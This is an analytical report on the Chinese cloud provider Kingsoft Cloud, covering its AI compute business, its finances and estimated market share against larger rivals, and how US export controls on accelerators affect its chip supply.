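# Kingsoft Cloud's share of China's cloud market and AI compute

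## What Kingsoft Cloud is and what its accounts reveal about its AI capacity

Kingsoft Cloud is a mid-sized Chinese cloud company that rents computing power, storage and data delivery to other organisations. Over the past two years it has moved from general-purpose cloud services towards renting out accelerators, the chips that do the calculations for AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Huawei's Ascend processors. No one has published its share of China's AI computing capacity, so any estimate has to start from its accounts.

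Kingsoft Cloud was founded in 2012, according to Google's stock-data page *Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Ltd*. It listed on Nasdaq in May 2020 and in Hong Kong in December 2022, according to ITBear's trade-press article *金山云三季度营收增四成，AI云收入翻倍仍面临盈利考验* (2026). Its largest shareholder is Kingsoft Corporation, the Hong Kong-listed software and games group behind the WPS office suite. Kingsoft Cloud's annual US filing, *Form 20-F*, shows that the electronics and car maker Xiaomi also holds shares. Kingsoft Corporation describes Kingsoft Cloud as an associate, an accounting term for a company it influences but does not control, in *金山软件公布2026年第三季度业绩* (2026), a sponsored page on the Chinese news site 财新网.

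Xiaomi owns shares in Kingsoft Cloud, which has its headquarters in Xiaomi's science park in Beijing. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, sat on Kingsoft Cloud's board until March 2026. Zou Tao is now Kingsoft Cloud's chairman and acting chief executive. The company's parent is registered in the Cayman Islands and has no operations of its own. Chinese law restricts foreign ownership of telecommunications services, so the parent controls part of the business through contracts with Chinese firms in which it owns no equity. Those firms brought in 69% of revenue in 2025.

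### How a cloud provider earns money from accelerators

A provider buys or leases servers that contain accelerators, installs them in a data centre with enough power, cooling and network capacity, and charges customers to use them. Its expenses are hardware depreciation (the purchase price spread over the hardware's working life), data-centre space, electricity and interest on any borrowing. Because accelerators depreciate at the same rate whether or not they are in use, profit depends on keeping them rented at a good price for long enough to recover their cost.

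Kingsoft Cloud sells accelerator capacity for two kinds of work, training and inference. Developers train a model by passing huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs improve, which can occupy thousands of tightly linked accelerators for weeks. Inference means running the finished model to answer requests. Each request needs far less computing than training, a provider can spread requests over many smaller groups of chips, and demand rises and falls with the number of users.

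Kingsoft Cloud divides its business into public cloud, which is its own infrastructure shared by many customers, and enterprise cloud, which is dedicated systems it builds for governments, hospitals, banks and other organisations. The AI business sits mostly in public cloud. In Benzinga's *Kingsoft Cloud Hldgs Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), a machine-made transcript of the August results call, management said it is replacing one-off enterprise projects with contracts under which it operates the system itself, and that it records the revenue from operating these systems as public cloud. Some of the recent contrast between booming public cloud revenue and flat enterprise cloud revenue is therefore due to how the company classifies revenue.

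### Revenue, servers and customers

Kingsoft Cloud's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives revenue of RMB9.56bn for 2025, up 22.8% from 2024. Public cloud accounted for RMB6.63bn and enterprise cloud for RMB2.93bn. Revenue from the AI business reached RMB2.96bn, about 31% of the total. At the end of 2025 the company owned two data centres and around 101,500 servers, and it leased more of both from suppliers.

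The server count is almost useless as a measure of AI compute, because a machine that stores video files and a machine that holds eight top-end accelerators each count as one server. The published total is compatible with about 16,000 accelerators if one server in fifty holds eight, or about 162,000 if one in five does. Even an exact count of accelerators would only partly measure AI compute, because performance differs several times over between chips of different makes and generations. The server count is also old, since the company's fixed assets have doubled since then.

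Billing is a better guide. In the third quarter of 2026 revenue rose 40.4% from a year earlier to RMB3.48bn, the fastest growth in five years. Public cloud revenue rose 57.3% to RMB2.76bn, while enterprise cloud revenue fell 0.6% to RMB0.72bn. AI gross billings, the amount the company invoices for AI cloud services, were RMB1.68bn. That was 115% more than a year earlier and equal to 61% of public cloud revenue, up from 45% in the same quarter of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *金山云收入创5年最快增速，九个月负债多了142亿元，利息把利润吃掉了* (2026), a news portal's analysis of the results. The percentage is approximate because billings differ slightly from recognised revenue. Yahoo Finance's *Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Ltd (KC) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Highlights* (2025) gives the year-earlier billings as RMB782m. AI billings therefore grew by about RMB900m while total revenue grew by about RMB1bn, so the rest of the business grew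 little.

Part of that increase came from higher prices. ITBear reported that the gross margin rose slightly to 15.5% in the third quarter, mainly because the company repriced existing AI contracts. In August, management had already described raising prices for both storage and computing power. The doubling of billings therefore overstates the growth in the number of accelerators in use, though the company does not disclose by how much.

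Xiaomi, Kingsoft Corporation and their affiliates, which the company calls its ecosystem, accounted for RMB0.92bn, or 26.5%, of third-quarter revenue, according to company figures in 新浪财经's *金山云Q3收入盈利双增长 AI云收入同比三位数增长* (2026). Their spending rose by a third over the year, but total revenue grew faster, so their share fell from about 28%. AI billings to customers outside the ecosystem rose 120%, according to 中金在线's *业绩与股价的反差 在金山云这份三季报能找到答案吗？* (2026). The article has a promotional tone, but the figure fits the rest of the accounts. Those customers include internet companies, AI laboratories, and makers of robots and self-driving cars. Kingsoft Cloud is therefore far from a captive supplier to Xiaomi, though losing Xiaomi's business would hurt it badly.

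Kingsoft Cloud expects that business to grow. In June 2026 its shareholders voted to raise the annual caps on its transactions with Xiaomi, which Hong Kong's listing rules require for continuing dealings with connected parties such as large shareholders. The caps for 2026 and 2027 now total RMB10bn, 39% more than before. They don't commit Xiaomi to spending anything, but they indicate the scale both sides have in mind. By comparison, two years of sales to the whole ecosystem, including Kingsoft Corporation, would total about RMB7.4bn at the third-quarter rate.

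### Renting out computing power and selling tokens

Most AI revenue comes from long-term rental, in which a customer takes a block of accelerators for a fixed period and pays whether or not it uses them. Liu Tao, a senior vice president, told analysts on the August call that this capacity is by its nature 100% utilised once sold, and that long contracts make the business relatively safe. The remaining risks are that a large customer fails to pay, or that newer chips have lowered the price of old ones by the time the contract ends.

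With model as a service (MaaS), Kingsoft Cloud runs AI models on its own accelerators and charges customers by the token, a small unit of text that a model reads or writes. The company therefore takes on the risk that a customer would bear when renting accelerators, including the expense of idle hardware if demand drops. Liu said the main hazards are that token prices fluctuate, customers may switch when a new model comes out, and the margin depends on how efficiently the provider runs each model. But each hour of computing can earn more than it would under a rental. Management counts MaaS among the higher-margin products that it expects to raise the company's operating margin to between 10% and 15% in the long run, from an adjusted 4.4% in the third quarter.

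Kingsoft Cloud has no large general-purpose model of its own and presents itself as a neutral cloud that sells other developers' models without favouring any. By November its platform offered more than 160 models to over 300 customers, and daily token use had roughly tripled in three months. Revenue from this model-as-a-service (MaaS) business is still small. ITBear reported that it makes up a high single-digit percentage of AI cloud revenue, a proportion that barely changed from the second quarter to the third. That would be between RMB120m and RMB150m a quarter. The rest of the AI business is largely capacity that Kingsoft Cloud provides and others decide how to use. This affects what its "share" of China's compute means, because the company may own or lease an accelerator for years without choosing what it runs.

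### How the company pays for its expansion

The balance sheet has grown much faster than revenue. In the nine months to the end of September 2026, fixed assets rose from RMB10.1bn to RMB20.7bn and total liabilities rose from RMB17.4bn to RMB31.7bn, while shareholders' equity fell from RMB9.3bn to RMB8.8bn. 凤凰网 calculates that liabilities rose from about 65% of assets to about 78%.

Ordinary borrowing accounts for only RMB2.4bn of the RMB14.2bn increase in liabilities. Amounts due to related parties grew by RMB2.5bn, to RMB5.4bn, and "other non-current liabilities" grew by RMB4.8bn, to RMB7.4bn. The results announcement did not name the related parties or describe the other liabilities. Related parties include major shareholders and affiliates, so Xiaomi and Kingsoft Corporation are the obvious candidates. Xiaomi is therefore probably a creditor as well as a shareholder and a customer. The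 balance-sheet line alone does not show how much of the amount due to related parties is loans and how much is unpaid bills or advance payments.

Interest expense has risen with the liabilities, from RMB154m in the first quarter to RMB205m in the third. Operating profit in the third quarter was RMB48m, less than a quarter of the interest expense, and the company made a net loss of RMB118m. About a third of the interest was a non-cash charge on customers' prepayments. Under accounting rules, a large payment made long before delivery can count as a loan from the customer that accrues notional interest. Without that charge, interest expense would have been about RMB137m, still nearly three times operating profit.

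Management described the same quarter in much healthier terms. Li Yi, the chief financial officer, said that operating cash flow covered almost 100% of the RMB6.2bn in cash that the company spent on capital expenditure (long-lived assets such as servers). Operating cash flow was indeed RMB6.195bn, up from RMB1.72bn a year earlier. But that is 1.8 times the quarter's revenue, so it can't all have come from the quarter's trading. Operating profit plus depreciation and amortisation comes to only about RMB1.3bn. Most of the remaining RMB4.9bn must have come from changes in working capital, most likely customers' prepayments, which the company said helped cover the spending.

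So the cash-flow claim and the growing liabilities are compatible, because a customer's advance payment counts both as operating cash flow and as an obligation to deliver computing later. These prepayments are strong evidence that the new machines will be used. They are weaker evidence of financial strength, because the company has already largely spent the cash for future service and must still pay for power, space and interest while it delivers. Li's statement also leaves out RMB2.2bn of equipment that the company acquired through finance leases in the quarter. At the end of September it held RMB6.2bn in cash and had about RMB25bn of unused credit, so an immediate cash shortage looks unlikely.

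### Which capital expenditure figure to use

Capital expenditure is the best public indicator of how fast the company is adding accelerators, but the totals it has published do not all include the same items.

| Period | RMB bn | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.1 | Capital expenditure "including those financed by third parties" | Kingsoft Cloud |
| 2025 | 5.0 | The same | Kingsoft Cloud |
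| Second quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | Capital expenditure plus leased and third-party-financed assets | Benzinga |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 2.8 | "Capital expenditure", with no further definition | Yahoo Finance |
| First half of 2026 | 6.2 | Capital expenditure plus leased and third-party-financed assets | Benzinga |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 8.45 | Cash spending of 6.2 and finance leases of 2.2 | ITBear |

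The two middle quarters of 2025 add up to RMB5.6bn, more than the annual report gives for the whole year. The annual figure must therefore use a narrower definition, despite its wording about third-party finance. On the August call, Li said that the RMB6.2bn for the first half of 2026, including leased assets, was over 75% of the previous year's total. That puts the 2025 total at no more than RMB8.3bn, and probably about RMB8.2bn, which also exceeds the annual report's figure, by some RMB3.2bn. The difference is most likely equipment the company leased.

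The broader figure is better for estimating computing capacity, because a leased accelerator does the same work as a purchased one, but it matters more not to mix the two definitions. Spending in the first nine months of 2026 was RMB14.7bn on the broad definition. That is about 80% more than the earlier broad figure of RMB8.2bn, with a quarter of the year still to come, but it looks like a tripling when compared with the annual report's narrower RMB5.0bn. The balance sheet supports the broad count. Fixed assets grew by RMB10.6bn net, and adding back RMB2.2bn of depreciation and amortisation from the second and third quarters brings gross additions to about RMB12.8bn, even before counting first-quarter depreciation.

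This money pays for network equipment and ordinary servers as well as accelerators. New equipment also takes time to earn revenue. Li described the 2026 investment as a foundation for revenue in 2027, and a machine that arrived in September contributed almost nothing to third-quarter billings. Billings therefore lag behind installed capacity, while price rises have the opposite effect.

In August Li kept the company's "base case" for 2026 capital expenditure, including leases, at RMB15bn. By the end of the third quarter the company had spent 98% of that. ITBear's report on the November call does not mention whether the company kept or changed this guidance, only Zou's assurance that it plans its spending prudently and on the basis of customer orders. To stay within RMB15bn, the company would have to spend no more than RMB0.3bn in the fourth quarter, when it spent at least RMB2.9bn in each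 of the first three. That is possible, since it buys in a few large batches and chip supply is uncertain, but it is more likely to exceed RMB15bn. The year's total would be about RMB17.6bn if fourth-quarter spending matched the first quarter's, and about RMB23bn if it matched the third's.

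## How Kingsoft Cloud compares with the five larger providers

Alibaba Cloud comes first in most published rankings of China's cloud market, while Kingsoft Cloud falls among the unnamed "others". The order of the remaining large providers (Huawei Cloud, Tencent Cloud, Baidu AI Cloud and ByteDance's Volcano Engine) depends on what the research firm counts.

### What each ranking counts

Mainland China's cloud infrastructure market was worth $14.7bn in the fourth quarter of 2025, according to the research firm Omdia's *Mainland China Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rises 26% in Q4 2025*. Omdia counts spending on rented servers, computing and storage (infrastructure as a service, or IaaS), tools for building software (platform as a service, or PaaS), and services that run a customer's code without the customer managing the machines. A third party must host the service and deliver it over the internet.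 Alibaba had 37% of the market, Huawei 17% and Tencent about 10%. The announcement gives no figures for Baidu, Volcano Engine or Kingsoft Cloud, which share the remaining 36%, about $5.3bn, with the state telecoms operators and many smaller firms.

Canalys, a research firm now part of Omdia, put Alibaba's share at 33% in the first quarter of 2025, Huawei's at 18% and Tencent's at 10%. Canalys revised its historical estimates at the time, so a change of about one percentage point may mean little, but Alibaba's gain is larger than that. Alibaba's share also depends on how the market is defined. The research firm Gartner, which counted only IaaS, put it at 32.8% for 2025, according to China Innovation Watch's *Alibaba Cloud's China IaaS share hits 32.8% on AI demand* (2026).

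None of these figures separates AI from ordinary computing. The consultancy Frost & Sullivan does so by counting only AI infrastructure, AI development platforms and paid access to models (MaaS). IT168's *沙利文全栈AI云服务报告* (2026) reports that Baidu came second in the consultancy's 2025 ranking, Volcano Engine third, and SenseTime, an AI company that also rents out computing power, fourth. Huawei and Tencent were outside the top four. By the first half of 2026, Volcano Engine had overtaken Baidu, and Tencent had moved into fourth place, according to 金融界's *机构：阿里云占中国全栈AI云服务市场份额42%* (2026). Omdia also estimates the size of the AI cloud market. It puts the 2025 total at RMB56.7bn, close to Frost & Sullivan's RMB59.6bn, and Alibaba's share at 38.1%, according to Alibaba Cloud's own account (阿里云, 2026).

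Huawei may still supply a lot of AI computing despite being outside the AI top five, because it sells chips and complete systems that customers run in their own data centres, and those sales are not cloud rental. 快科技's *中国混合云市场首破千亿！华为拿下最大份额* (2026) reported that the research firm IDC ranked Huawei first in hybrid and private cloud, which includes systems dedicated to one organisation, for the second half of 2025.

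IDC also ranks providers of language models through MaaS. Alibaba led in the first half of 2026, followed by Zhipu, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, and then Volcano Engine, according to 东方财富网's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%* (2026). The figures come from IDC's tracker of the AI software market, so they presumably reflect sales. A ranking by tokens could look quite different, because it would favor providers that serve large volumes at low prices. Without the starting level, the tripling of Kingsoft Cloud's daily token use doesn't indicate its share.

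| Measure | Period | Market size | Leading providers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | Fourth quarter of 2025 | $14.7bn | Alibaba 37%, Huawei 17%, Tencent about 10% | Omdia |
| AI cloud | 2025 | RMB59.6bn | Alibaba 40.1%, Baidu 16.6%, Volcano Engine 13.4%, SenseTime 7.1% | IT168 |
| AI cloud | First half of 2026 | RMB58.1bn | Alibaba 42%, then Volcano Engine, Baidu, Tencent, SenseTime | 金融界 |
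| Language models through MaaS | First half of 2026 | Not given | Alibaba 46.6%, Zhipu 10.6%, Volcano Engine 10.2% | 东方财富网 |
| Hybrid and private cloud | Second half of 2025 | RMB101.5bn | Huawei first | 快科技 |

### Working out Kingsoft Cloud's share

Kingsoft Cloud's public cloud revenue is the part of its accounts closest to Omdia's definition of the market. In the third quarter of 2025 it was RMB1.75bn, or about $246m. The whole market was worth $13.4bn, according to Omdia's *Mainland China's cloud infrastructure market accelerates to 24% growth in Q3 2025*, so Kingsoft Cloud's share was about 1.8%.

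A year later, Kingsoft Cloud's public cloud revenue was RMB2.76bn. The best available guide to the market total is Omdia's forecast that spending would grow 26% in 2026. If that rate held in the third quarter, the market was about $16.9bn and Kingsoft Cloud's projected share was about 2.4%. The projection is 2.3% at the 2025 exchange rate of about 7.1 yuan to the dollar, and 2.5% at the rate of about 6.6 that analysts were using by September 2026.

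The market has probably grown faster than Omdia forecast, which would make Kingsoft Cloud's true share smaller. Alibaba's cloud revenue rose 53% in its latest quarter, according to *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) in the newsletter Second Order. Alibaba had 36% of the market a year earlier. If its revenue in Omdia's categories grew at the same pace and the market grew 26%, the other providers' combined revenue would have grown only about 11%. That seems too low, since even Huawei Cloud was growing 14% in late 2025 and demand has strengthened since. The calculation is rough because Alibaba's cloud revenue includes foreign sales. If the market grew 40%, Kingsoft Cloud's share would be about 2.1%, and if it grew 57%, Kingsoft Cloud would have gained no share.

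The definitions also differ in several places. Kingsoft Cloud's public cloud revenue includes content delivery, which Omdia does not list, and income from systems that the company operates for a single client. Omdia, in turn, might count some of what Kingsoft Cloud books as enterprise cloud. If all of Kingsoft Cloud's revenue were counted, its share would be about 3% at most. Its enterprise cloud revenue of RMB2.93bn in 2025 was about 2% of the RMB145bn that IDC gives for the hybrid and private cloud market that year.

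Kingsoft Cloud's share of AI cloud is larger. Its 2025 AI revenue of RMB2.96bn equals 5.0% of Frost & Sullivan's market total and 5.2% of Omdia's. That would put it below SenseTime but not far from the named companies.

Its share then seems to have fallen. AI gross billings were RMB1.33bn in the second quarter of 2026. If the first quarter's billings were between that and the RMB782m of the third quarter of 2025, the half-year total was between RMB2.1bn and RMB2.7bn, or 3.6% to 4.6% of the market. Growth rates also suggest a fall. The market as Frost & Sullivan measures it grew 124% in the first half of 2026, while Kingsoft Cloud's AI billings grew 82% in the second quarter. They grew 115% in the third quarter, so the company may have stopped losing share.

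Most of Kingsoft Cloud's AI business is renting out accelerators, for which IDC publishes a narrower market total. China's AI infrastructure market was worth RMB19.9bn in the first half of 2025, according to Stock News' *China's AI IaaS Market Reached 19.87 Billion Yuan* (2025). Kingsoft Cloud's AI billings were about RMB0.73bn in the second quarter. If they were no higher in the first quarter, its share of this market was at most about 7%.

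These figures are all shares of customer spending. ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba also run large numbers of accelerators for their own apps, and most of that work brings in no cloud revenue from outside customers. Kingsoft Cloud rents out nearly all of its hardware, so its share of revenue probably overstates its share of the hardware.

### The six providers side by side

Only some of the six providers publish cloud revenue figures that can be compared directly. ByteDance is privately held, and Tencent reports its cloud business together with other services. Each estimate in the table is the provider's market share multiplied by the total size of the market, with both figures taken from the same research firm.

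| Provider | Latest cloud revenue | Growth on a year earlier | Own AI models | Own AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Cloud | RMB48.4bn, second quarter of 2026 | 45%, then 53% in the next quarter | Yes, Qwen | Yes, Zhenwu |
| Huawei Cloud | About $2.5bn, fourth quarter of 2025 (estimate) | 14%, third quarter of 2025 | Yes, Pangu | Yes, Ascend |
| Tencent Cloud | Undisclosed; about $1.5bn, fourth quarter of 2025 (estimate) | Undisclosed | Yes, Hunyuan | Some designs; volumes undisclosed |
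| Baidu AI Cloud | No comparable total; AI cloud about RMB9.9bn in 2025 (estimate) | No comparable figure | Yes, Ernie | Yes, Kunlun |
| Volcano Engine | Undisclosed; AI cloud about RMB8.0bn in 2025 (estimate) | Undisclosed | Yes, Doubao | Some designs; volumes undisclosed |
| Kingsoft Cloud | RMB3.48bn, third quarter of 2026 | 40% | No large general-purpose model | No |

Estimates from the investment bank Jefferies can be used to check the middle of the table. Jefferies put the combined second-quarter capital expenditure of Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu at RMB126bn, or 176% of their cloud revenue, according to 金融界's *中国云厂商资本开支转向智能算力，BAT二季度资本开支同比增105%，长期投入仍较美国同业克制* (2026). If both figures cover the same three companies, their cloud revenue was about RMB72bn. Subtracting Alibaba's RMB48.4bn leaves roughly RMB23bn for Tencent and Baidu together, more than seven times Kingsoft Cloud's revenue in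 that quarter.

Kingsoft Cloud depends on AI much more than Alibaba Cloud does. AI-related products earned Alibaba Cloud RMB12.4bn in the second quarter, about a quarter of its cloud revenue, according to 新浪财富汇's *阿里云二季度营收484.37亿元增长45%，AI收入连续12季三位数增长如何兑现？* (2026). The proportion at Kingsoft Cloud was 43%. Alibaba's total cloud revenue was nearly 16 times Kingsoft Cloud's, but its AI revenue was only about nine times as large.

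### Whether neutrality is an advantage

In August, analysts from Goldman Sachs and UBS asked Kingsoft Cloud's management how a company without its own models or a large user base could hold its position. Management replied that rivals with their own models have to sell them, whereas Kingsoft Cloud's sales staff can offer whichever models customers like most, such as GLM. It also said that neutrality keeps the company on good terms with all the leading model developers. Kingsoft Cloud works with some of them to run their models efficiently, which can involve unpublished weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Management said the company matches the developer's own efficiency in some cases.

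This argument depends on good models from independent developers, which have become more common. According to Benzinga's transcript, management said that Chinese programmers were moving from foreign models to GLM and K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot. Zou Tao returned to the subject in November, citing growth in open-source models and in demand for inference, according to ITBear's *金山云 Kingsoft Cloud Holdings Limited 2026 年第三季度业绩电话会文字稿* (2026).

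Kingsoft Cloud's customer mix gives the argument some support. Revenue from outside the Xiaomi-Kingsoft ecosystem grew about 43% in the year to the third quarter, while revenue from inside it grew by a third. In the second quarter, revenue from the five largest outside customers rose 51%. The AI laboratories among them might well prefer not to rent computing from a company whose models compete with theirs. But none of them has publicly said that this was why it chose Kingsoft Cloud, and price or chip availability would also explain the growth.

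The freedom to sell any model also matters directly only for MaaS, which brings in about 4% of Kingsoft Cloud's total revenue, because customers that rent accelerators bring their own models. Even in MaaS, Alibaba or Tencent can easily copy this neutrality by hosting open models next to their own. Some of Kingsoft Cloud's suppliers also compete with it. Zhipu, which develops the GLM models that management gave as an example, sells access directly and has the second-largest share of the market.

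Jefferies argues that Alibaba and Tencent depend less on cloud sales to pay for AI hardware, because they can also use it to raise the click rate on their advertisements, improve shopping recommendations and cut the cost of their own research. Kingsoft Cloud has no consumer business that could earn back the cost of idle accelerators. Xiaomi and Kingsoft Corporation partly make up for this as steady customers, but they don't pay for capacity they haven't bought.

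Alibaba Cloud has higher margins than Kingsoft Cloud. In the second quarter its adjusted EBITA, a measure of operating profit, was RMB5.6bn, or 11.6% of revenue, while Kingsoft Cloud's adjusted operating margin was 4.0%. The two measures differ slightly, and much of Alibaba's advantage may come from the scale of its older cloud business rather than from its models or chips. In May the wider Alibaba group reported its first operating loss since 2021, partly because of AI spending, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). But Alibaba can sustain such losses for longer than Kingsoft Cloud can. Alibaba also expected annual recurring revenue from models and services to reach RMB10bn in June, or about RMB2.5bn a quarter. That is roughly 17 to 21 times Kingsoft Cloud's MaaS revenue in the third quarter.

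Growth rates don't show a benefit from neutrality either. Alibaba Cloud grew faster than Kingsoft Cloud in both of the latest quarters, from a far larger base. Kingsoft Cloud's share of AI cloud revenue probably fell in the first half of 2026, when it should have risen if large numbers of customers were leaving integrated providers for neutral ones.

Integration also has drawbacks when chips are scarce. Omdia found that a shortage of advanced AI computing held back Tencent Cloud in the third quarter of 2025, while Tencent divided what it had between cloud customers and its own products. Alibaba's chief executive now expects cloud growth to slow to between 30% and 45% until more of its own chips are ready, as Sean reported. Customers that the larger providers cannot serve have to go elsewhere, but Kingsoft Cloud can serve them only if it can get chips itself. Some of its recent growth, and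 its success in raising prices, may therefore come from the shortage rather than neutrality. Once supply improves, customers who came for neutrality should stay at similar prices, while those who came for capacity will compare Kingsoft Cloud with larger and more profitable rivals.

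## Which chips Kingsoft Cloud can obtain under US export controls

Kingsoft Cloud does not design accelerators, so its growth depends on what other companies are allowed to sell or lease to it. As of December 2026, Chinese-made accelerators are its most accessible supply. Exporters need a US licence to ship Nvidia's H200, an older but still powerful chip, to a Chinese cloud company, and Nvidia's newest chips are effectively off limits. A US rule published in November also restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in other countries.

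### How the US rules developed

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first restricted AI chip exports to China in October 2022. Its rule covered certain advanced chips, supercomputer projects and dealings with some companies on the Entity List, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's briefing *New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items to China*. The Entity List names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods.

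BIS scored each chip by multiplying the trillions of operations it performs per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions, with a score of about 4,990. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links and could still be exported to China without a licence.

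BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed that gap when it took effect on 17 November 2023. It dropped the link-speed test, so a score of 4,800 alone was enough to require a licence. It also covered some weaker chips with high computing power for their size. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored about 2,370, just under the limit of 2,400 for a chip of its size. The H100, by comparison, scores about 15,800.

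In April 2025 the US government imposed a licence requirement on the H20 as well, then agreed that summer to grant licences. But a US licence doesn't guarantee delivery, because the Chinese government has also become an obstacle. Its regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20, and in September they reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying another chip that Nvidia had made for China. Regulators also reportedly pressed state-funded data centres to use only Chinese accelerators.

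In January 2026 the US loosened its policy on more powerful chips. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that BIS would refuse licences for them with case-by-case review. The change applies to the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips, according to BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026). The ceiling is a score of 21,000. The H200 qualifies at about 15,800, more than six times the H20's score, but Nvidia's later B200, at about 36,000, does not.

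The conditions in the Federal Register cap a seller's shipments of a product to China and Macau at half of what it ships to customers in the United States. If American customers received a million H200s, buyers in China and Macau together could receive at most 500,000. The Chinese recipient must also screen its customers to keep prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely.

Screening customers is a heavier burden for a company that rents out chips than for one that uses them itself. The US added Zhipu, whose GLM models Kingsoft Cloud sells, to its Entity List in January 2025. Kingsoft Cloud presumably could not rent licensed H200s to Zhipu, but it might still be able to run Zhipu's openly published models on them for other customers.

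On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, even if the chips go to a subsidiary elsewhere (Rosenbaum and Levitt 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). The requirement dated from 2023, but exporters had become unsure whether it still applied after BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce a broader set of controls, the AI Diffusion Rule.

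Chinese companies had apparently taken advantage of the uncertainty. *US closes loophole that allowed Chinese-owned subsidiaries located outside China* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) suggested that purchases by their subsidiaries could explain a 366% jump in Malaysia's AI chip shipments. In June, *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (BIS, 2026) confirmed that the requirement also covers products containing the chips, such as servers. The BIS guidance (2026) did, however, let legitimate data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had "until further notice".

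Chinese companies could still rent chips that foreign companies owned in data centres outside China. BIS restricted this in a rule it published on 19 November 2026. According to a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and qualifies for an exception.

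Sources differ on when the rule takes effect. Morrison Foerster gives 19 November, while Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reported that it takes effect in 90 days. Both could be right if the data-centre requirement has a 90-day grace period, which would end in mid-February 2027.

These rules depend on where a company has its headquarters, so they apply to Kingsoft Cloud, which is registered in the Cayman Islands but headquartered in Beijing.

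### What Kingsoft Cloud says about its supply

In its annual report for 2025, Kingsoft Cloud warns that tighter export controls could restrict its access to semiconductors, directly or indirectly. A company that buys complete servers can be affected indirectly, because it can lose access to a chip when its supplier does. But the warning is weak evidence of a shortage, since companies listed in the US routinely disclose risks that never materialise.

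Kingsoft Cloud does not appear to be on the Entity List. Neither management's August answer about chip supply nor 凤凰网's analysis of the third-quarter results mentions a listing. Investors would expect to hear about one, because it would keep the company from obtaining many ordinary US components and software, as well as accelerators. This evidence is indirect, and BIS changes the list often, so a supplier would need to check the current version.

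On the August call, an analyst asked how chip procurement had progressed "since June", without explaining the date. An obvious possible reason is the guidance of 31 May, which concerned deliveries to Chinese companies' operations abroad. Kingsoft Cloud's annual report describes a business that operates in China, so any effect on the company was probably indirect. Larger companies that could no longer equip their foreign subsidiaries would have competed harder for the chips available in China.

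Management's reply suggests a simpler explanation, that purchases had looked low in one month. Tian Kaiyan, a senior vice president, said monthly spending is volatile because the company makes a few large purchases. Li Yi added that July could not represent the whole third quarter.

Tian also said that the market had been hearing about limited supply since 2023, called the difficulty "a new norm", and thought it had not greatly held back China's cloud and AI industries. Kingsoft Cloud had responded by working with more partners and suppliers and by making its systems compatible with more Chinese chips, which Tian considered particularly good for inference. In Benzinga's transcript of the answer, Tian did not name any supplier or chip model.

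Kingsoft Cloud's third-quarter spending supports the claim that its purchases were uneven rather than blocked. Spending on equipment, including leases, rose from RMB3.3bn in the second quarter to RMB8.45bn in the third. Even if equipment prices had doubled, the company would have acquired about 28% more equipment than in the second quarter. The total doesn't show how much of the equipment was accelerators, or whether suppliers delivered late.

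The next results call took place on 24 November, five days after BIS published its remote-access rule. According to ITBear's transcript, Zou Tao said that technology, supply and demand, and regulation were interacting in more complex ways, but that "short-term fluctuations" did not change the industry's potential. His remark is too general to show whether Kingsoft Cloud's own supply had worsened since August.

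### Buying, leasing, managing and renting abroad

A Chinese cloud company can get computing power in four main ways, and the US rules affect each differently.

| Route | Effect of the US rules | Kingsoft Cloud's documented use |
|---|---|---|
| Buying accelerators for use in China | The H200 needs a licence; Nvidia's newest chips are effectively unavailable | Yes, but it does not disclose the makes |
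| Leasing equipment in China | The same limits apply to the chips inside | Yes, including RMB2.2bn of finance leases in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Managing customers' machines | The customer or its supplier must obtain the chips lawfully | Partly; it operates systems for clients but does not say who owns the accelerators |
| Renting capacity abroad | The November 2026 rule restricts it | Not documented |

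Leasing mainly helps Kingsoft Cloud add machines without paying the full price at once. A leased H200 must enter China under the same licence conditions as a purchased one. A leasing company might already hold chips that entered China before the rules tightened, which would give Kingsoft Cloud faster access to them. But US controls also cover some transfers within a country, so transfers of chips already in China may still be restricted.

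Kingsoft Cloud could get work managing clients' machines without having to obtain the chips itself. In August it described an agreement to jointly build and operate a cloud for public services with Yunshang Gansu, a partner in north-western China. It also said that Galaxy Stack, its software for private AI systems, could now manage several mainstream makes of Chinese accelerator. Both would suit public-sector customers under pressure to buy Chinese hardware. But in describing the Gansu project, the company did not break down the investment by partner, so it may still have to supply some of the equipment.

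The November rule may affect Kingsoft Cloud's customers more than its own fleet, because the company is not known to rent capacity abroad. For example, a Chinese AI laboratory that trains models in Malaysia might have to move that work to China, where Kingsoft Cloud could compete for it.

### Chinese accelerators and rivals' own designs

Tian's preference for Chinese chips in inference has a technical basis. Slow links or frequent faults during training delay every accelerator working on the model, whereas an inference provider can move requests elsewhere when one small group of chips fails.

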